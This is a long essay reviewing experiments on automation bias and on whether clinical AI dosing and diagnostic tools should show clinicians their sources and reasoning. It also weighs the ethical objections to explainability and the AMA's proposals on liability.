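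Errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

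Reasons and sources might reduce this bias by making advice easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. But it also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### What an experiment has to include

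An experiment can show whether a display helps clinicians catch errors only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. In such a study, a display that persuaded clinicians to accept all advice would get a perfect score.

The display must also vary, so that some clinicians see the wrong advice with reasons or sources and others see the same advice without them. A third group that gets no advice is useful because it shows how many mistakes clinicians would have made anyway.

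These experiments need many cases of wrong advice. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of wrong doses when the screen shows no reasons or sources, and researchers want to detect a fall to 45% when it does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, they need about 170 decisions about wrong doses with each version of the screen. If only one dose in ten is wrong, they need about 1,700 decisions in total with each version.

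Researchers usually deal with this by making the advice wrong more often than it would be in a hospital. But participants who keep seeing strange recommendations may become suspicious and check more closely than a pharmacist who has just approved fifty good doses. These experiments may therefore overestimate how many errors clinicians would catch at work.

### Antidepressants with right and wrong recommendations

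In an early experiment with this design, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician went through five scenarios without AI and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI system. A third of the recommendations were wrong. One was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom it is a poor choice.

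The recommendations came alone or with one of three explanations. The first was a placebo, only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The second highlighted four features of the patient's history. The third gave prescribing rules that two specialists had written, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Five other specialists had rated every drug for every patient, and the best choice scored 1, a fair one 0.5 and a poor one 0.

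Without AI, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with it.

| What came with the recommendation | Score when it was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, wrong recommendations significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, but correct recommendations did not significantly raise them. The clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as they were with no advice.

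The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations shown with features of the patient's history. It was significantly below the score without AI, but it doesn't show that explanations make wrong advice more harmful, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The right comparison is with the 0.298 for wrong recommendations alone, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The prescribing rules had the best score with wrong advice, but that could also easily be due to chance. Rules are the closest of the three to a source, because a doctor can check whether a rule applies to the patient, so they would be worth testing again with more decisions.

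Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants wouldn't form an opinion of one system's accuracy. This makes the experiment cleaner, but also unlike using the same dosing program every day.

### Biased models and X-rays

An explanation can reveal a model's mistake without helping the clinician who sees it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI predictions, and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations on the X-rays and 231 to see the predictions alone.

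| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have been a strong warning. A similar explanation in a dosing tool would be a chart showing that the recommended dose depended mainly on the patient's postcode.

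Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have done nothing or may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. This result does not justify relying on explanations of this kind to undo most of the damage from a biased model.

### Where doctors look when a dose is unsafe

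In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked what 19 intensive care doctors looked at while choosing sepsis doses in a simulated hospital room. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an AI screen. Each doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluids and a vasopressor. The screen then showed the AI's doses, either safe or unsafe, with four explanations at once: similar cases from the training data, the estimated value of the options, predicted mortality and the most important features. The doctors could then change their doses.

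The glasses counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so the doctors noticed that something was odd. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

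The doctors mostly kept away from the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final doses differed from the AI's by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when its advice was unsafe and by 0.04 when it was safe. The fluid results were less reassuring, because the doctors' final doses were about as close to the unsafe advice (155 mL an hour away) as to the safe advice (171 mL an hour away). Nagendran and colleagues showed all four explanations every time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the doctors would have done worse without them.

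*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the 2025 simulation in which doctors changed 46% of their prescriptions, had similar results. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they still let some unsafe ones through. They paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Remarks from a colleague also persuaded a minority of doctors to follow an unsafe recommendation.

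A likely reason for these results is that doctors recognise an unsafe dose by comparing it with what they already know. A chart of the inputs that influenced the model's recommendation doesn't show the right dose. Doctors can spot an extreme dose without the chart, and it may not help them spot one that is only twice what it should be. The drug label can help with the smaller error because it gives the correct dose independently of the model. It is therefore reasonable to expect sources to help more than explanations of a model, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues with members of the public was consistent with this.

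### Reasons from a language model

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which doctors may find easier to check than a chart. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

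Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures don't support this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. The improvement seems to have come instead from GPT-4 being right more often when prompted to reason step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), and from radiologists being somewhat more likely to follow it when it was right. Both effects are useful, but neither involves catching the model's errors.

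The list of five diagnoses was much worse, with radiologists adopting its top suggestion 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The groups did not all see errors on the same cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A dosing tool that offers several regimens could have the same problem if all of them assume the wrong kidney function.

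Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that exposed doctors to erroneous advice from a language model. The published version reported that the advice reduced their accuracy despite their training.

### Doctors who read every citation

The most relevant study of cited sources is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a language model system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their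 original answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
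| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations seem to have helped physicians reject wrong advice when they judged that the cited passages didn't support it. CORA was wrong in 48 cases where the physician had been right. In 25 of these, the physician found no support in the cited passages and nearly always kept the right answer. In the other 23, the physician thought a passage supported the wrong answer, and abandoned the right one 15 times.

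Convincing citations may make wrong advice more dangerous, but the figures can't prove it because the researchers didn't control how convincing the citations were. Physicians who were already unsure and found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined both to rate its citations as supportive and to switch. All the physicians also saw citations, so nobody knows how many of the 48 right answers they would have kept if CORA had shown only its answer. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

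The conditions were also unusually good for checking. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a prestigious title wouldn't influence the ratings. A doctor in a clinic can skip the passages, and the title may impress them. So it is worrying that even careful readers often misjudged passages that were on the right topic but didn't establish the answer.

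An outdated source can support a wrong drug dose. A doctor who read the outdated citalopram label correctly would still accept the old, higher dose unless the screen also showed the label's date. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, which may be true for their exam questions but isn't true of drug doses in general.

### Ask Eolas and antibiotic prescriptions

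*Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation at a London teaching hospital that tested prescribing with a tool that cites its sources. Eolas is an app that hospitals in England use to give staff access to their guidelines. Ask Eolas adds a language model that answers questions from those guidelines, with a rationale and links. The researchers randomly assigned 45 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to prescribe for simulated patients with one of three tools, including Ask Eolas.

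| Tool | Prescriptions that matched the guidelines | Median confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines as PDF files | 7 of 15 | 72 |
| Eolas app | 9 of 15 | 68 |
| Ask Eolas | 15 of 15 | 94 |

The scoring was strict, so a nine-day course counted as an error if the guideline specified ten. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons with Ask Eolas. Recalculating Fisher's exact test from the counts gives about 0.002 against the PDF files and 0.017 against the app. This is weaker evidence than the paper reports, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. With only 15 prescriptions, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%.

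The study can't show whether the citations contributed to this improvement, because Ask Eolas also let people type questions in ordinary language, found the relevant section and summarised it in a few lines. To isolate the citations' effect, the researchers would have needed a fourth group using Ask Eolas without the links. They also reported no wrong answers from the tool, so its users had no errors to catch. One participant said the links "helped me trust the answer", but that trust was helpful only because the answer was right.

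More than half of the clinicians given the PDF files got the prescription wrong even though they had the complete source in front of them, mostly because they misread complicated flowcharts and nested text. The doctors who took the RxQA test with drug labels had similar trouble.

### How often clinicians check, and how long it takes

Waldock and colleagues recorded on video how participants used the citations, and report that they "regularly engaged" with them. The paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether participants opened the sources or only saw that they were there. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked about one answer in ten, but they were not clinicians.

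The time needed to check a source depends heavily on how the tool presents it. A reference that gives only an author and a year can take minutes to trace, but a highlighted passage is much quicker to check. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16-question session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which allows roughly 75 to 115 seconds to read each question, answer it twice and judge up to five highlighted passages. Checking one highlighted passage about a dose should therefore take well under a minute.

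Opening the source is only one step in catching an error. The source must also reveal the error, and the clinician must recognise it, so

$$\text{share caught}=P(\text{opens})\times P(\text{source reveals error})\times P(\text{recognises it})$$

where each probability applies to the cases that passed the step before. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong recommendations that look reasonable. Clinicians open the sources for 30 of them. The sources reveal the error in 20, because a drug label can't show that a creatinine result is out of date. The clinicians recognise it in 12. These numbers are invented, but they show why a link that works perfectly may still catch few errors.

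Checking is easier when the evidence is already on the screen. For chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that explanations designed for verification help readers look back at the original evidence. A clinician who wants to check a drug label usually has to look it up elsewhere, unless the tool quotes the relevant row.

### Dosing studies that measure patients' outcomes

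Catching more errors should benefit patients, but studies of AI dosing so far provide little evidence on this. In *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of AI dosing for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is small. Eight of the studies were on warfarin and five were on tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs.

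Twelve of the 16 studies were retrospective. In a typical retrospective study, software predicts doses or drug levels for past patients, and researchers compare the predictions with the patients' records. Alaqab and colleagues report that AI models often predicted more accurately than conventional methods, but few studies looked at outcomes such as bleeding or organ rejection. A retrospective test also has no clinician deciding whether to accept a dose, so it can't measure how seeing sources affects that decision.

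Trials of model-informed precision dosing do involve real patients. In 2018, Neely and colleagues reported a prospective study of 252 adults on vancomycin. In the first year, when staff adjusted doses to the trough level, 8% of patients developed kidney injury. The rate was 0% and 2% in the next two years, when staff used Bayesian software to aim for a total exposure. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared successive years rather than randomly assigning patients, so other changes in care may have contributed to the drop.

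The randomised DOLPHIN trial, which Ewoldt and colleagues published in 2022, compared model-informed dosing with standard dosing of several antibiotics in 388 intensive care patients in the Netherlands. Patients stayed in intensive care for a median of 10 days with model-informed dosing and 8 days with standard dosing, but the difference was not significant. These studies tested whether dosing with a model works better than dosing without one. Neither compared different displays of the model's sources, so their results can't show whether visible sources help.

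The warfarin trial COAG couldn't show this either, because it concealed the doses from the clinicians, so nobody at the bedside could question them.

### The safety net at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. A language model reviews the record at several points during a visit. A green tick means the model found nothing of concern. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert marks a serious problem that the clinician must view before continuing. The model gives a reason for the colour and suggests an action. Its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines but don't require it to return citations.

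Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, a decision-support tool. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. For treatment, that meant one fewer visit with an error for about every 14 visits.

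The effect on patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. These data were available for only about 38% of patients. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the use of independent reviewers makes the error figures more credible.

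This is strong evidence that a language model can reduce mistakes in ordinary care, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons or sources, because everyone in the AI group saw the same kind of alert. The early results suggest that giving a reason isn't enough. During the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts corrected only slightly more of the serious problems than those who didn't. The effect grew after Penda introduced coaching, feedback on each clinician's record and encouragement from colleagues.

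The study also provides little evidence of how well clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but harm is reported only if someone notices it. Errors that the tool misses are a particular concern with the green tick, which Penda added because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. If the model misses an overdose and shows a green tick, a clinician may be less likely to look for the problem than without the tool. An experiment could test this by planting errors that the tool fails to flag.

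### A trial that would isolate the sources

Researchers could measure the effect of visible sources by keeping the tool and its recommendations the same and changing only the display. They could begin with a simulation, where wrong doses can't hurt anyone. Chanda and colleagues propose showing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports the answer, evidence that only matches its topic, evidence that contradicts it, or no citations. For dosing, the wrong recommendations should include several types of error, such as using an outdated creatinine result, using an unsuitable population model, or taking the dose from the label row for patients with healthy kidneys. A link to the label might help clinicians catch the last error but not the other two.

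A trial in hospitals would come next. Researchers would randomly assign pharmacists to a plain screen or to one that also shows the date of each input, the name of the dosing model and the relevant guideline passage. They couldn't plant wrong doses, so they would rely on errors that occur in normal care. Specialists who didn't know which screen the pharmacist had seen would later use drug levels measured after the dose to help decide which recommendations were wrong. The software would record which sources the pharmacists opened and how long they spent on each order. The researchers would also count the right doses that pharmacists rejected, because pharmacists could catch more errors simply by rejecting more recommendations.

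If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the earlier calculation gives 1,700 recommendations per screen. The researchers need more than that because decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be alike. If each pharmacist sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation between those decisions is 0.05, the number rises by 45% to about 2,500 per screen, which a few large hospitals could manage.

Proving a benefit to patients would be far harder. Suppose sources reduce the acceptance of wrong doses from 60% to 45%. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, that prevents 1.5 wrong doses per 100 patients. Suppose also that one in ten of those doses would have injured the patient's kidneys. If 10% of patients have a kidney injury under the plain screen, sources would lower the rate to 9.85%. Detecting that difference would take more than 600,000 patients per screen. A trial of sources should therefore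 measure the number of wrong doses that reach patients as its main result and track kidney injuries as a safety check.

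## The argument that clinicians need to see the sources

Until someone runs a trial of visible sources, the case for them depends on an argument, which can be written in five steps:

1. A tool's recommendations are sometimes wrong for the patient in front of the clinician.
2. Some of these errors show in the sources.
3. A clinician who sees the sources can find those errors in the time available.
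4. The clinician answers for the prescription and must be able to justify it to the patient.
5. Therefore, the tool should show clinicians its sources.

Premises 1 to 3 are about safety and premise 4 is about responsibility, so someone who doubts that clinicians catch many errors could still think a doctor shouldn't sign for a dose without knowing where the recommendation came from. The argument also assumes that showing sources does little harm, which may not be true, since sources take time to read and citations can make wrong advice more convincing.

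Ethicists have mostly debated the broader claim that medical AI must be explainable. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, concluded that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against unexplainable algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

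### How often the tool is wrong

Every dosing tool is sometimes wrong, so premise 1 is true, but how much it supports the conclusion depends on the error rate. The checking time needed to catch one error is

$$\text{time per error caught}=\frac{t}{p\,s\,d}$$

where $t$ is the time spent on each recommendation, $p$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $s$ is the share of those whose sources reveal the error, and $d$ is the share of revealed errors that the clinician recognises. Suppose checking takes 30 seconds, 10% of recommendations are wrong, 40% of those errors show in the sources and clinicians recognise half of them. Each error caught then costs 25 minutes, which is cheap if the error would have doubled a patient's dose of vancomycin. If only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, each costs about 42 hours, and a hospital could probably prevent more harm by spending that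 time on something else.

### London's objection from accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where medical knowledge is incomplete, testing whether a recommendation works is more important than explaining it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Persuasive explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy harms patients.

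This is a good argument against requiring doctors to understand how a model works, but a much weaker one against showing them its sources. Doctors who can't explain how lithium works still measure its level in the blood, because the toxic dose is not far above the effective one. They need to know when the patient last took a tablet, since the usual target assumes a sample taken about 12 hours later, and a sample taken after three hours will look too high. They also check the patient's kidney function. Proof that lithium is effective does not make these checks unnecessary.

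A dosing model's proven accuracy is an average over the patients in a study, so it can't show whether the creatinine result in today's calculation is three weeks old. To apply that average, someone also has to know which patients the developers tested the model on. London's standard of proven accuracy therefore requires at least one source, a description of those patients.

Critics of unexplained models often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. London replies that the network was accurate about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a purpose nobody had tested. He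 is right, but a doctor can avoid that mistake only by knowing what the network was tested for and how hospitals had treated the patients in its training data. Two lines about that data would be enough, without an explanation of how the network works internally.

Amann and colleagues reply to London that medicine's reliance on unexplained treatments doesn't excuse leaving out an explanation when one is possible. That reply is incomplete if providing the explanation makes the tool less accurate, which is London's concern. Showing the date of a creatinine result doesn't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the calculation. But a hospital can lose accuracy if it rejects a more accurate neural network in favour of a pharmacokinetic equation because the equation is easier to trace.

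Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend choosing a less accurate but interpretable system in some cases, because clinicians may prefer it and a more accurate tool doesn't help patients if clinicians don't follow it. Suppose doctors choose the right dose 80% of the time on their own. If an opaque tool is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only half of cases, 87.5% of patients get the right dose. If a clearer tool is right 90% of the time and doctors follow it in 90% of cases, 89% do. But this advantage depends on clarity making doctors much more willing to follow the tool, and in the experiments with the AI Clinician, explanations didn't have that effect.

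Another version of London's view distinguishes today's patient from future ones. According to *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial on the ethics of medical AI, Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify everyday clinical decisions, and that the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it could improve care later. But seeing the sources of a dose mainly helps today's patient, as when a clinician learns that the creatinine result is out of date before giving the drug.

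### Ghassemi's objection to explaining single predictions

In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations of individual predictions a "false hope". One of their main examples is the heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected a model's output. A bright patch over the lung doesn't show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model relied on what a doctor would have looked for. The methods that produce these explanations are also approximations, so they can be wrong about the model without the doctor being able to tell.

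Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explanations and recommend thorough testing as a more direct way to make AI safe. They still think explanations are useful for studying a model's overall behaviour. For example, Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays but had actually learned to recognise the machine used for the sickest ones. Explanation methods can help developers find such a fault before the tool is used on patients.

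Some of these objections also apply to links to sources:

| Objection | Explanations of a model | Links to sources |
|---|---|---|
| Proven accuracy is enough | Strong | Weak, because average accuracy can't show whether today's inputs are right |
| The account may not match what the software did | Strong for approximate methods | Weak for recorded inputs; strong for citations added after the answer |
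| Clinicians fill gaps with their own assumptions | Strong | Strong when a passage is on the right topic but doesn't give the dose |
| It may reassure people about wrong advice | Strong | Strong |
| It takes time and skill | Strong | Weak for a date or a weight; strong for a research paper |

The difference is greatest in the second row. A feature attribution is an estimate of what happened inside a model, while the date and value of a creatinine result are facts the software can copy from the record. A panel of similar past patients is also an estimate, though it looks like a source.

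Amann and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, such as a model's poor performance in a group missing from its training data, from random errors caused by noise or recording mistakes. They expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors. Clinicians who can see the inputs can also catch some random errors, such as a patient's mistyped weight.

### Time and skill

Premise 3, that clinicians can find the errors in time, is the weakest of the five steps. Amann and colleagues, who think explanations are necessary, acknowledge that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system. Skill is a separate problem. A few more minutes would not have been enough for the doctors who failed most of the harder drug questions with the label in front of them.

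Clinicians can realistically check some sources but not others. A doctor can notice in seconds that a weight is wrong or a blood test is old, and in perhaps half a minute that a row quoted from a dosing table is for patients on dialysis. Judging whether a population model suits a very heavy patient requires training that most prescribers don't have. Assessing a trial properly can take even an expert an afternoon.

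Software can check each patient against the model's documentation, as a warfarin program could do for untested gene variants. This can reduce the skill doctors need, because they would only have to decide what to do about a mismatch, not find it themselves.

### Leaving the checks to someone else

If prescribers don't have enough time and skill to check the sources behind AI recommendations, a hospital could have others do it, just as engineers inspect an aircraft's maintenance records on behalf of passengers.

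A pharmacist is the obvious person to check an AI's recommendations. Chen and Tao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults*, describe AI that identifies older patients taking risky combinations of drugs. In their account, pharmacists still validate the alerts and weigh each drug against its purpose, the patient's kidney and liver function, frailty, life expectancy and preferences. The AI's output serves as information, not as advice on what to prescribe. This is a sensible division of work, but pharmacists still need to see the sources, because they can't check the date of a creatinine result if the software doesn't show it.

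A formulary committee, the group that decides which drugs a hospital uses and how, can examine everything about a dosing tool that is the same for all patients. This includes the population model, the training data, the guideline behind the target and the results of local tests. Six people could spend a whole day on this review and still use far less time in total than hundreds of doctors each opening the same paper. The committee would have to repeat the review whenever the developer updates the tool, and it cannot check data specific to each patient, such as that morning's blood test.

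A second automated system can check what the committee can't. It can block a dose calculation based on an old creatinine result, compare the weight with last week's, or run another population model. If a rule can catch an error reliably, the software should apply it, and relying on a tired doctor to catch the error instead is poor design. But a fixed limit on how old a result can be won't suit every patient. A three-week-old result may be fine for a healthy outpatient, while one from eight hours ago may already be misleading for someone whose kidneys are failing. The software can flag a result as possibly outdated, but someone who knows the patient has to decide whether it is still usable.

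Checks also catch fewer errors than they seem to when they rely on the same data. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong doses, a pharmacist misses 40% of them and a second program misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 20 wrong doses get through. Now suppose 30 of the 100 come from a wrong weight in the record, which the pharmacist and the program both use. Neither catches those 30, and both miss 14 of the other 70, so 44 get through.

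With these alternatives, clinicians need to see fewer of the sources, but they still need to see some. Each source should be visible to whoever can judge it, and the prescriber mainly needs the ones that have to match the patient. In a small clinic at night, where there may be no pharmacist or committee to judge the others, the prescriber could need nearly all of them.

### Justifying the prescription

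Premise 4 would support showing clinicians the sources even if they seldom caught an error. Amann and colleagues connect this premise to informed consent, a patient's agreement to treatment after learning its nature and risks. They argue that a doctor should at least be able to explain what an AI system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. They add that a patient who later finds out that a recommendation came from an opaque system may reasonably ask for an explanation the doctor can't give.

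One could object that demanding to see the sources asks more of AI than of ordinary medicine. Patients rarely ask which study set the dose of their antibiotic, and "this is the standard dose" is usually an acceptable answer. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplainable AI with diagnosing idiopathic disease, which has no known cause. Doctors treat patients with such diseases and tell them that nobody knows why they are ill.

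The objection holds for the arithmetic of a dose, which a doctor can justify by explaining that the hospital has tested the software, but not for choices that depend on what the patient wants. As Amann and colleagues point out, a system designed to maximise survival may not suit someone who cares more about reducing suffering. To discuss that with the patient, the doctor has to know what the recommendation is meant to achieve and what the alternatives are. A link to the evidence helps with this, but an explanation of the model's calculations usually doesn't.

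### Who should be liable

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If doctors have to use a particular product and it causes harmful errors, the AMA would hold the hospitals, health systems, insurers or vendors responsible.

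Doctors still bear some responsibility under this position. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported in late October that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses.

The AMA represents physicians, whom patients would sue, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, one of its examples is directly about sources. In it, a tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician cannot verify the inputs. Blaming the physician for that seems unfair, but it could happen. In an Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim describes, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities avoided liability because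 its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Doctors' organisations are asking to see the sources as well. Alisa Pierce (2026), in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the AMA plans to work with developers and regulators on standards for decision support tools, such as a requirement to attribute evidence. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* adds that concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explainability. This fits with the request for legal protection, since doctors want to see the evidence and not be held liable for errors they couldn't have seen. The AMA's position leaves open what a doctor owes the patient when the evidence was easy to check.

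### Whether a visible source shifts the blame

A policy the AMA held before November would align liability with whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. By that principle, a visible source moves some blame to the clinician. A pharmacist can't prevent the overdose without seeing the creatinine date, but one who ignores "creatinine 21 days old" printed in red above the dose should share the blame, because the overdose was then easy to prevent.

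Not every link should have the same effect. If the date is two clicks away, the case against the pharmacist is weaker, and if the only clue is on page 60 of a linked guideline, there is hardly a case. A pharmacist with 60 orders and five links on each would need two and a half hours to spend 30 seconds on every link, and no hospital schedules staff for that. A vendor that adds the links and writes "clinicians must verify all sources" in the manual has protected itself more than the patient. It may also have defined "using the tool as intended" so strictly that few doctors would qualify for the protection the AMA wants.

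US law already has a standard that could be adapted to checking sources. According to an AMA statement of principles, a federal rule against discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The rule doesn't cover wrong doses in general, but if the same test were applied to sources, a court would ask which ones a careful clinician would have opened in the time available, and whether the developer had put the important facts where that clinician would see them.

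Records of which links clinicians open would become evidence in such a case. They could show that a doctor ignored a clear warning, or that the vendor had put the warning on a page almost nobody found. Keeping these records could also encourage clinicians to open every link without reading the sources. Amann and colleagues cite a related worry, that doctors may follow a system's output dogmatically to avoid blame. A hospital could reduce both problems by telling staff in advance how it will use the records and by not treating a click as proof of care.

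Injured patients have difficulty finding out who was at fault. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told reporters that the parties "may point to one another" and may already have reallocated liability by contract, according to Medical Brief. A complete trace could show, for example, that the laboratory sent the right creatinine value and the hospital's software converted it wrongly, but an audit log can provide that trace without adding anything to the doctor's screen.

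### An urgent dose and a planned one

The strength of the argument depends on the decision, as two invented cases show. In the first, a man in intensive care has septic shock, and a tool recommends doubling his norepinephrine, a vasopressor. His monitor shows an average blood pressure of 52 mmHg, below the target of 65. His doctor has about a minute to decide. The reading may be wrong. If the pressure sensor is 20 cm above his heart, the monitor will read about 15 mmHg too low. His real pressure would then be about 67, and he wouldn't need the extra drug.

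The other patient is a 66-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who starts chemotherapy next Tuesday. A tool recommends carboplatin and paclitaxel every three weeks. Doctors commonly calculate the carboplatin dose with the Calvert formula,

$$\text{dose in mg}=\text{target exposure}\times(\text{kidney filtration rate}+25)$$

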